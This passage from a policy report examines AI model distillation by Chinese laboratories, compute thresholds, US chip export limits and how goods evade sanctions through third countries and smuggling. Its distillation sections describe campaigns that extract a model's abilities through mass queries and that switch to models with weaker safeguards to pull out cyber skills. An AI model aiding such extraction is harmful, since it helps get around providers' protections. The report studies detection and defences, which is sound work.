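In August Lambert went further, arguing in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning grew, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had probably come out too late to help train Moonshot's Kimi K3. A few weeks later the US agencies said Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to help train K3. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

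Another explanation, from the technology blog Interconnected, is that Chinese laboratories distil because they lack good training data. The blog also said that China's biggest technology companies needed extraction much less than independent laboratories did. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later count, in which Alibaba ranked first.

Timing doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory might need about that long to collect a new model's answers and train on them, or to work out the methods itself.

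Epoch AI, whose estimate falls between the two camps, thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and can save much more for a narrow skill. The tenfold figure matters because Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But even a several-fold saving can bring a model under a compute threshold. With a fivefold saving, a developer could match a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP using 8 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU's threshold.

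### Changing the compute count or the definition

A regulator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. This would count the missing compute, but it would also put weak models over the threshold. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student would count as a frontier model because its total would include the compute used to train Claude or GPT, although it failed more than 80% of the harder mathematics problems. Developers also often don't know how much compute was used to train a commercial teacher. And because so much text on the internet now comes from AI models, almost every new model has had some teachers that nobody can identify.

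Counting only the compute that produced the training text avoids these absurd results, but it adds almost nothing to the student's total, as the R1 example shows. A compromise would add the teacher's compute only if the student's own training compute passed some lower limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. That would exempt the small Llama model, but it would still depend on the developer's honesty about where its training text came from.

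New York tried to change the definition instead. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That threshold would have missed some capable students. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half speed, the 32-billion-parameter student's entire training, including Alibaba's share, would have cost about $4 million. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so they would not have applied to a newcomer with one excellent $20 million student. Legislators later replaced their definitions with California's, which do not mention distillation.

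This kind of definition would work best combined with a capability test. A developer that used another model's outputs to train a model above the lower compute limit would have to test the new model for the dangerous abilities that concern the regulator. The regulator would then not need to know how much the teacher had contributed. The tests should probably be broad, because Anthropic found that a distilled student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training text contains little about those subjects.

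### Limiting who can use a teacher

Customer checks could make extraction harder. Anthropic now requires some users to prove their identity when it suspects them of reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. A government could require such checks of every provider above a certain size. But many customers reach models through intermediaries, and the provider may see only the intermediary's name. Laboratories can also avoid the checks by buying conversations that other people have already had with a model, since they never become customers of the provider. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, and Martindale considers it much harder to stop than direct extraction.

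Providers can also withhold their strongest models from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to extract abilities from its restricted Mythos models. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will withdraw general access to its other models, because customers who build software on them are too valuable.

A less drastic step is to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and *The Distillation Game* found that student models learn less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learn something. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting a teacher model's reasoning lowered the scores of students trained on it, including two that were already fairly capable. The US agencies want companies to go further and subtly alter their answers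 to suspected distillers. But if the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing why.

Safeguards at one company can lead distillers to turn to another. Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, whose safeguards weakened the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then moved some of this work to an older Claude model and to a rival American laboratory's best model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

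The main argument for sharing signals of distillation between laboratories is that each company sees only the requests that reach its own systems. A cloud company that resells a model may also promise its customers not to show their requests to the developer. CNAS proposes an industry forum whose members would exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, but not the prompts themselves. Matching fingerprints at two companies would point to a single campaign. The Frontier Model Forum already shares some information, but xAI was not a member in June. Companies also worry that sharing could break antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers, so CNAS wants the government to publish guidance on both.

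A government could also prohibit access outright. CNAS wrote in June that BIS did not treat a model's answers as subject to export controls, and it recommended an emergency order to stop American companies from serving named foreign developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) has since described the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. It warns that foreign customers can now lose access to a model overnight by administrative order. That risk may push some of them towards Chinese models, including distilled ones.

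A ban on distillation would be very hard to enforce because, as War on the Rocks points out, any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it, and rejects the word "theft" because a distiller never obtains the model's parameters or code. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* accepts that the benefit to distillers is uncertain but still favours precautionary action. Precaution is a reasonable basis for low-burden measures such as sharing signals, but a weaker one for cutting off whole countries.

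### Detecting distilled models

Companies have mostly found extraction by looking for patterns in their traffic, such as huge numbers of similar prompts about one skill. This can expose a campaign before the student model exists, but finding out whether a finished model learned from bought conversations requires examining the model itself. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to distillation. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model could also have learned to say this from the many Claude conversations on the internet.

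In October, Chen and Du (2026) tried a statistical test for distillation, described in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. The teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the suspect models were Llama models with 3 billion. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions, because a distilled model should predict it better.

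For each question i, the test compares how likely the suspect's score sᵢ would be for a distilled model and for an independent one, then adds up the results:

Λ = Σ ln [P(sᵢ | distilled) / P(sᵢ | independent)]

A high total score suggests distillation. Scores on single questions were very weak evidence, with an AUC (the chance that a distilled model scores higher than an independent one) of 0.64 to 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of independent cases, the single-question test caught fewer than 10% of distilled ones. When Chen and Du pooled all 500 questions, the scores of the two groups did not overlap.

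Pooling helps because a small difference adds up faster than random noise. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.67 means the two groups' averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. With 500 independent questions, the gap between the totals would grow by a factor of √500, to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions aren't fully independent, so the true gap is smaller, but it was large enough here to detect distillation. Training the suspect models on reworded versions of the teacher's reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't hide the distillation.

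The test separated 100 small models perfectly, but it is not ready for enforcement. With 50 independent comparison models, the lowest false-alarm rate it can certify is about 2%, so a regulator who tested 50 innocent developers might expect to accuse one of them. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would take about 1,000 comparison models, each of which would be expensive to train at frontier scale. The test also assumes that the suspect's developer trained it in the same way as the comparison models.

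The hardest condition to meet is that the 500 questions must come from the suspect's own training data. Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner has logs of what the suspect's developer asked. A company that has traced a campaign to a particular laboratory may have such logs, but it already has good evidence of extraction. If the laboratory bought its conversations from a reseller, the teacher's owner may still have the questions in its records but would not know which of its millions of customers' conversations to test.

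## Setting a performance limit for exported chips

A regulator can enforce a limit on chip performance without knowing how a model was trained, because a chip's speed is printed in its specifications and a laboratory can check it. The United States has limited the performance of AI chips sold to China since October 2022. Because the limits are public, manufacturers can design chips to fall just below them, as Nvidia has repeatedly done.

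### Measuring a chip

The main US measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

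Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a figure that already includes the formula's factor of 2. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. When formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. TPP excludes the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

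The second measure divides this score by the size of the die, the piece of silicon that does the work:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

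BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule restricts data-centre chips with a density of 5.92 or more if their TPP is at least 1,600, so all four would need a licence. Ten equal chips would have a TPP of about 1,580 each and would not be restricted, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

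### Chips designed to the limit

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. It did not use density. Nvidia's A100 was just over the score limit and exactly at the transfer limit.

Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The H800 had more than three times the score at which restrictions applied, but it needed no licence because its links were slow enough. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

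The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, with TPP and density worked out by the 2023 formulas.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

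A year later BIS concluded that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. Its 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was the test Nvidia had designed chips to avoid. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800 or it exceeded the density limit described above.

BIS also created a lower tier for chips that a rich buyer could still use to train large models. It covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence.

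Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed out of both tiers. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. Its die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, about 9% below the 3.2 line. A slightly faster H20 would have crossed the first line, and the same chip on a die a tenth smaller would have crossed the second. Nvidia also made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700, just under the limit of 4,800 for consumer chips. Both chips are examples of bunching in product design, which is visible without a statistical test because Nvidia publishes the specifications.

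The density limit did make this expensive, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized die to deliver 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. But the H20 kept the H100's fast links, which the new rule no longer counted, and had faster memory than the H100.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters for every token. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, the chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, which is enough for about 48 tokens. An H20 can read enough for 57, so it generates a single user's answer about a fifth faster.

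The H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters here, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and at 8-bit precision the H20 could do enough arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens a second.

A company that serves many users at once can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so arithmetic becomes a larger share of the work. In this example the H20 stays ahead until there are about 44 simultaneous users, and with hundreds of users the H100 is far faster. Very long answers, like those reasoning models write, shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also reread stored data about each user's conversation, which can't be shared between users.

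Reinforcement learning also depends on generating text, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. Generation takes fewer operations per token than training, but memory slows it down, so it can take up much of the running time. In pre-training, the chip processes a lot of text each time it reads the parameters, and the H100's faster arithmetic makes it almost seven times as fast as the H20.

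As developers moved to reasoning models, a limit on arithmetic speed alone became a worse proxy for how useful a chip was for AI. The H20 was well suited to the growing work of running those models.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October.

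### The January 2026 rule

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory. The January 2026 rule put this into practice. BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip has both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

BIS had finally limited bandwidth, but it set the ceiling more than 60% above the bandwidth of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling nine months earlier. BIS named AMD's MI325X as another eligible chip. With a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, it falls just under the limits, so BIS seems to have set them to fit existing products.

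The rule also caps volume. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the TPP the manufacturer has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. This makes it pointless to design another chip just for China, because a chip with no American sales has a quota of zero. According to the rule's summary, eligible chips must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

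The cap is loose in other ways. It grows with American sales, and a separate cap applies to each eligible product. It counts every chip ever shipped to an American customer, even though American data centres are already retiring H200s, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

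Exporters must certify that the chips are not for military use and that the sales will not delay American orders. They must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other countries or territories, including Russia and Iran. Without BIS's approval, a buyer that rents out the chips may not give anyone the exporter has not disclosed the parameters of models trained on them.

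An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. Earlier rules relied on the chip speed listed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Because of the testing, chips made in Taiwan also pass through American customs, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

Testing can't show what happens to chips after delivery. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify how chips are used inside China, where buyers can move them, shell companies can hide who benefits, and civilian and military work overlap.

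The rule also sets no limit on a chip's link speed, memory capacity or peak power, although exporters must declare all three and the laboratory checks the first two. It does not limit how many chips one buyer may connect, either. BIS adopted a limit on total TPP in November 2026, but it applies to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

### Choosing the limits

This history suggests that how a regulator combines measures matters as much as which ones it picks. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by weakening just one feature. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the A800 and H800 would both have needed licences. The 2023 rule could restrict a chip on more than one ground, and Nvidia had to cut most of the H20's arithmetic performance to avoid them all.

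Every added measure also covers chips that nobody meant to restrict. This is especially true of density, which rises as manufacturing improves, so ordinary chips eventually exceed a fixed limit. BIS foresaw the problem and exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the exemption depends partly on how a company advertises its product.

A regulator should assume that manufacturers will build up to any published limit and that buyers will purchase in bulk. The limit should therefore be lower than the performance that seems dangerous in a single chip. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 158 million, and about 67,000 H20s would match it. The extra chips require more money, electricity and engineering time, and these are the only obstacles that a limit on individual chips creates. If the regulator would still worry about a buyer with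 those resources, it needs a lower limit or a cap on volume.

Lowering the limit below the performance of chips that Chinese factories can supply in quantity costs American companies sales and denies China little. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a similar warning from a constituent, who expected foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill the gap.

How quickly regulators revise the limit also matters. The A800 and H800 stayed legal for about a year and the H20 for about 18 months, long enough for Nvidia to sell a great many. Announcing a change in advance can lead buyers to purchase even more before it takes effect. BIS defended the sudden start of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

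Case-by-case review avoids giving designers a fixed target, since an official can refuse a chip that meets every published limit. It is practical when applications are few, and BIS expected the January rule to add only about 100 a year. But discretion shifts the pressure from chip designers to officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The best approach is probably a fixed performance ceiling that no official can waive, with case-by-case review of chips below it.

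### Whether legal sales help or harm

Nvidia argues that selling to China serves American interests. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, while those who can't get them will help Chinese chipmakers improve.

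Tang and Tran think the H200 policy gives China the computing power without the dependence. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only for companies that also buy Chinese chips, under a 70:30 ratio, and has warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they must. Tang and Tran expect imported H200s to be a stopgap until Chinese factories can supply more chips.

Later events mostly support them. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that Washington was licensing more buyers while deliveries stayed negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China.

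AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk. Nvidia can't have booked most of those as sales that quarter, since $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each.

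Beijing rationed chips that Washington had allowed companies to export. This counts against Huang's argument but does not refute it, because Chinese officials made their choice after three years of controls had shown them that American supply could stop. Nobody knows what they would have done without that experience.

The gain in capability is easier to establish. AsiaOne reported that several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of these chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. Not all of this computing power is additional, because, as Tang and Tran point out, a company that can buy chips may rent fewer abroad. But the chips add computing power as soon as they arrive, while any lasting loyalty to American technology depends on Beijing's permission, so a regulator should give more weight to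 the gain in capability.

### Limits at the chip factory

Some companies that are barred from buying a restricted chip can design one and pay another company to make it. Most designers use a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, and US export rules apply to foreign foundries that use American technology. The foundry knows the die's size and manufacturing process, but it has largely had to take the designer's word for how fast the finished chip will be and who will use it. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that BIS thought some designers had misrepresented both.

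The best-known case involves Huawei. US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for the company since 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS later reported that more than two million such dies had reached Huawei through intermediaries.

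The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. Such grounds include the designer being approved by BIS or counting as "authorized". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an authorized designer must give the foundry information for BIS about its own customers.

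The foundry can also rely on a transistor count, which it can estimate from the die's area and the manufacturing process without trusting the designer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the presumption no longer applies if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry packages it outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Packaging joins dies and memory into a working chip. Its location matters because a buyer who received bare dies could combine several small ones into a powerful processor.

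The limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS was therefore already treating memory as a sign of a chip's purpose in its factory controls, a year before it set a numerical limit on bandwidth in the H200 rule.

A transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip with the same design and 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the 4,800 limit. It would still legally need a licence, but the presumption would no longer alert the foundry. A lower transistor threshold would close this gap but would require more checks on phone and laptop processors, some of which have more than 20 billion transistors.

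In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the exemptions by designer instead, removing some ways of overcoming the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese company therefore can't regain the lost exemptions by opening a design office in another country. It might still regain them through a front company that hides its owner, which a foundry couldn't detect by counting transistors.

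## Tracing goods sent through third countries, from sanctioned trade to AI chips

Exporters and foundries can check a chip's specifications, but a restricted chip can still reach China if a buyer in another country sends it on. People who divert chips this way try to hide it, but they can't easily hide every trace because customs officials usually record a shipment twice, when it leaves one country and when it enters another. For more than twenty years, economists have looked for evasion in the differences between these records.

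### Two records of the same shipment

The trade-gap method compares what one country reports exporting with what the other reports importing. For each product:

gap = ln(exports reported by the sender) − ln(imports reported by the receiver)

If Hong Kong reports sending $100 million of a product to mainland China, and China reports receiving $80 million, the gap is ln(100/80), or about 0.22. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used this measure to study evasion of Chinese import taxes. They calculated the gap for 1,663 products in 1998 and compared it with China's tariff and value-added tax on each.

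For each percentage point of additional tax on a product, the imports China reported were about 3% lower relative to the exports Hong Kong reported. Suppose Hong Kong reports exporting $100 million each of two products, and China reports receiving $80 million of the first. If the tax rate on the second is ten percentage points higher, the estimate predicts that China will report receiving about $60 million of it.

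Importers seem to have done this mainly by mislabelling goods as similar products with lower taxes. At any given tax rate, the gap was wider when closely related products were taxed less, which is when a false label saves the most money. Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods. In 1996, for example, the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types of furniture than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform furniture taxes in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

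The average gap, by contrast, could not be used to measure evasion. It was negative because China typically reported receiving more than Hong Kong reported sending. Hong Kong passed on more than five times as many goods from other places as it exported directly, and Chinese customs apparently recorded some of these as coming from Hong Kong. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because there was no reason for these errors to rise with the tax rate. Detecting diverted chips requires a similar pattern, such as a gap that opens when a rule takes effect or appears only for restricted products.

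The route goods take can also be evidence of evasion. Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005), in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, found that traders sent a larger share of goods through Hong Kong when Chinese tariffs were higher, although the detour had no legal tax advantage. Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu, in *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions*, applied the method to a blockade. After Ukraine cut off trade with its coal-rich Donbas region in March 2017, Russia reported a sharp rise in imports of Ukrainian anthracite, while Ukraine reported exporting none to Russia. Ukraine's anthracite imports from Russia also jumped, which suggests that some of the blockaded coal came back through Russia.

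### Rerouting around the sanctions on Russia

The best-studied recent case of rerouting followed the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move among them with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly export records from the EU and Britain for 2017 to 2023. It compares how exports to these three countries and to the rest of the world changed after the sanctions, for both sanctioned and unsanctioned products. Including unsanctioned products helps separate rerouting from other causes, such as a growing economy, which would raise imports of everything.

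Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose 20–45% more than exports of other goods. The new routes appeared within two to four months. About half of the extra exports were missing from the import records of the countries listed as their destinations. In 2017–21, Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic reported receiving 89–110% of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them. In 2022 they reported receiving only 30%, and the rest had apparently stayed in Russia on the way.

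The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, through Russia in February 2023. Losses of these goods then fell relative to losses of unsanctioned goods, though they did not stop. Rerouting was weaker for products that companies usually buy with letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment. The banks have to check the customer and the deal, so they probably act as a second line of enforcement.

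*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), a later version of the work, found that this rerouting offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact on Russia's trade. But for more than 450 product lines, the extra exports to the three countries replaced over half of the lost direct sales, and for portable computers they exceeded the lost sales.

That estimate also covers only one group of intermediaries. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) covers all routes because it uses Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. It compares imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned products before and after the invasion. Imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%,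 and about two-thirds of that increase consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries.

Overall, Russia's imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023, so other routes and suppliers replaced about half of what it had lost, or a d of about 0.5 in the earlier forecast's terms. Any smuggled goods missing from the customs records would make the true d higher. However, companies that had relied on sanctioned imports lost 14% of their revenue compared with other companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20%, which would be surprising if they had secretly replaced most of what they needed.

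The evidence is less clear on whether Russia replaced the goods it needed most. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for a third of all sanctioned products, but for two-thirds of strategic ones. That would be bad news for anyone trying to restrict AI chips. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) examined 50 types of goods critical to weapons production and found that the value of Russia's total imports of them had fallen by more than half. Both results can be true because the first study counted products and the second measured their dollar value. A country can replace most of the items on a list and still lose most of the value if the items it can't replace are the expensive ones.

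China now supplies about 75% of these critical goods, up from 25–30% before the war, but Hong Kong rather than mainland China took over most of the trade in processors and some other integrated circuits. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that Western-designed chips still reach Russia through Hong Kong. Sjöholm (2026), in *Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation*, found that direct Chinese exports replaced only part of what the EU had sold to Russia, and that intermediaries supplied a substantial additional share but not all of the rest.

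Prices provide a check on these quantities. In 2025 China charged Russia around four times as much for the critical goods as it charged other customers, a premium of around 300%. Russia's average premium across all its suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. If a country spends half as much as before and pays 50% more for each item, it gets only a third as many items. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about cause, and they have not yet established why the overall premium has recently declined.

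Governments have been slow to act against intermediary countries. In 2023, the EU created a legal tool to restrict exports of particular goods to a third country that keeps passing them on to Russia. KSE Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research centre, reports that the EU first used it in 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. Intermediaries are reluctant to stop partly because the trade is worth a lot to them. The extra Western exports to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan in 2022 equalled 8–11% of those countries' annual economic output.

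### The tankers outside the price cap

Western governments also tried to reduce Russia's oil income without stopping its oil exports. Since December 2022, companies from the G7 countries and their allies have been allowed to ship or insure Russian crude bound for third countries only if it sells at or below a set price. This price cap therefore depends on Russia needing Western ships and insurance. Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of non-Western tankers that operate without Western insurance.

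*Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025) reports that by November 2025, Western-linked tankers carried only 27% of Russia's crude exports. Shadow tankers already under sanctions carried 65%, and other shadow tankers 7%. Lin (2026), of S&P Global, put the Western-linked share at 23% in January 2026. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that tankers with mainstream insurance carried 74% of refined product exports in December 2025, so the price cap still covered most of those.

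Governments had blacklisted 621 tankers by then, but the November figures show that a blacklisted ship can keep sailing. Pressure on one set of operators also shifts cargo to another. Lin (2026), in *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat*, found that Russian companies carried more of the crude themselves when some flag registries, which give ships their nationality, cracked down on shadow tankers from other countries. The Russian companies' loadings rose from 16.1 million barrels in May 2026 to 18.7 million in June.

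Almost none of this trade disappeared. Russia's seaborne oil exports in December 2025 were 11.3% higher than a year before. The cap's designers wanted the oil to keep flowing, and Russia had to pay for the extra ships, so the higher exports don't mean the cap failed. Russia's fossil-fuel revenue in November 2025 was the lowest since the invasion, but falling oil prices explain at least part of that.

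*The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) models how Russia's shadow fleet of tankers grows in response to the price cap on Russian oil. In the model, a lower cap or stricter enforcement unexpectedly harms Russia less, although every version of the policy studied harms it to some degree. A strict cap gives Russia more reason to expand the fleet early, and once it has the ships it can sell outside the cap for years. This result is modelled, not measured, but the same danger applies to chips. If a rule pushes people to pay once for a lasting alternative, such as a smuggling network or a domestic chip factory, later enforcement has less effect.

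### What the chip cases have established

Most official cases against chip smugglers describe the same general pattern, in which a company that seems entitled to the chips buys them for somebody else, and false documents conceal what the goods are or where they are going. A seller who checks only the company that signed the contract will miss this.

The clearest evidence comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to China, and investigators seized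 over $50 million worth of chips. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the scheme, but those charges are only allegations.

The Super Micro prosecution described earlier involves far more money but had produced no convictions by November 2026.

The Megaspeed affair is even bigger, and much less certain. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large amounts of Nvidia hardware. US officials confirmed in November 2026 that they were investigating it. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report, describes divisions within the Trump administration over the affair. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry, and that US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in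 June 2025.

Bloomberg nevertheless found that Megaspeed later imported Nvidia chips worth $787 million, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both things could be true if Megaspeed bought the chips from server makers or resellers, so a chipmaker cutting off a customer does not by itself stop the supply. *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (Kagi News, 2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, adds that the company recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted hardware. The records do not show that any of the hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US attorney general has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive.

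| Case | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas |
| Gong and Yuan | Not stated separately | Charges |
| Super Micro co-founder and two others | A substantial portion of $2.5 billion of servers | Charges |
| Megaspeed | $13.3 billion of contracts, with no record of delivery to China | Investigation |

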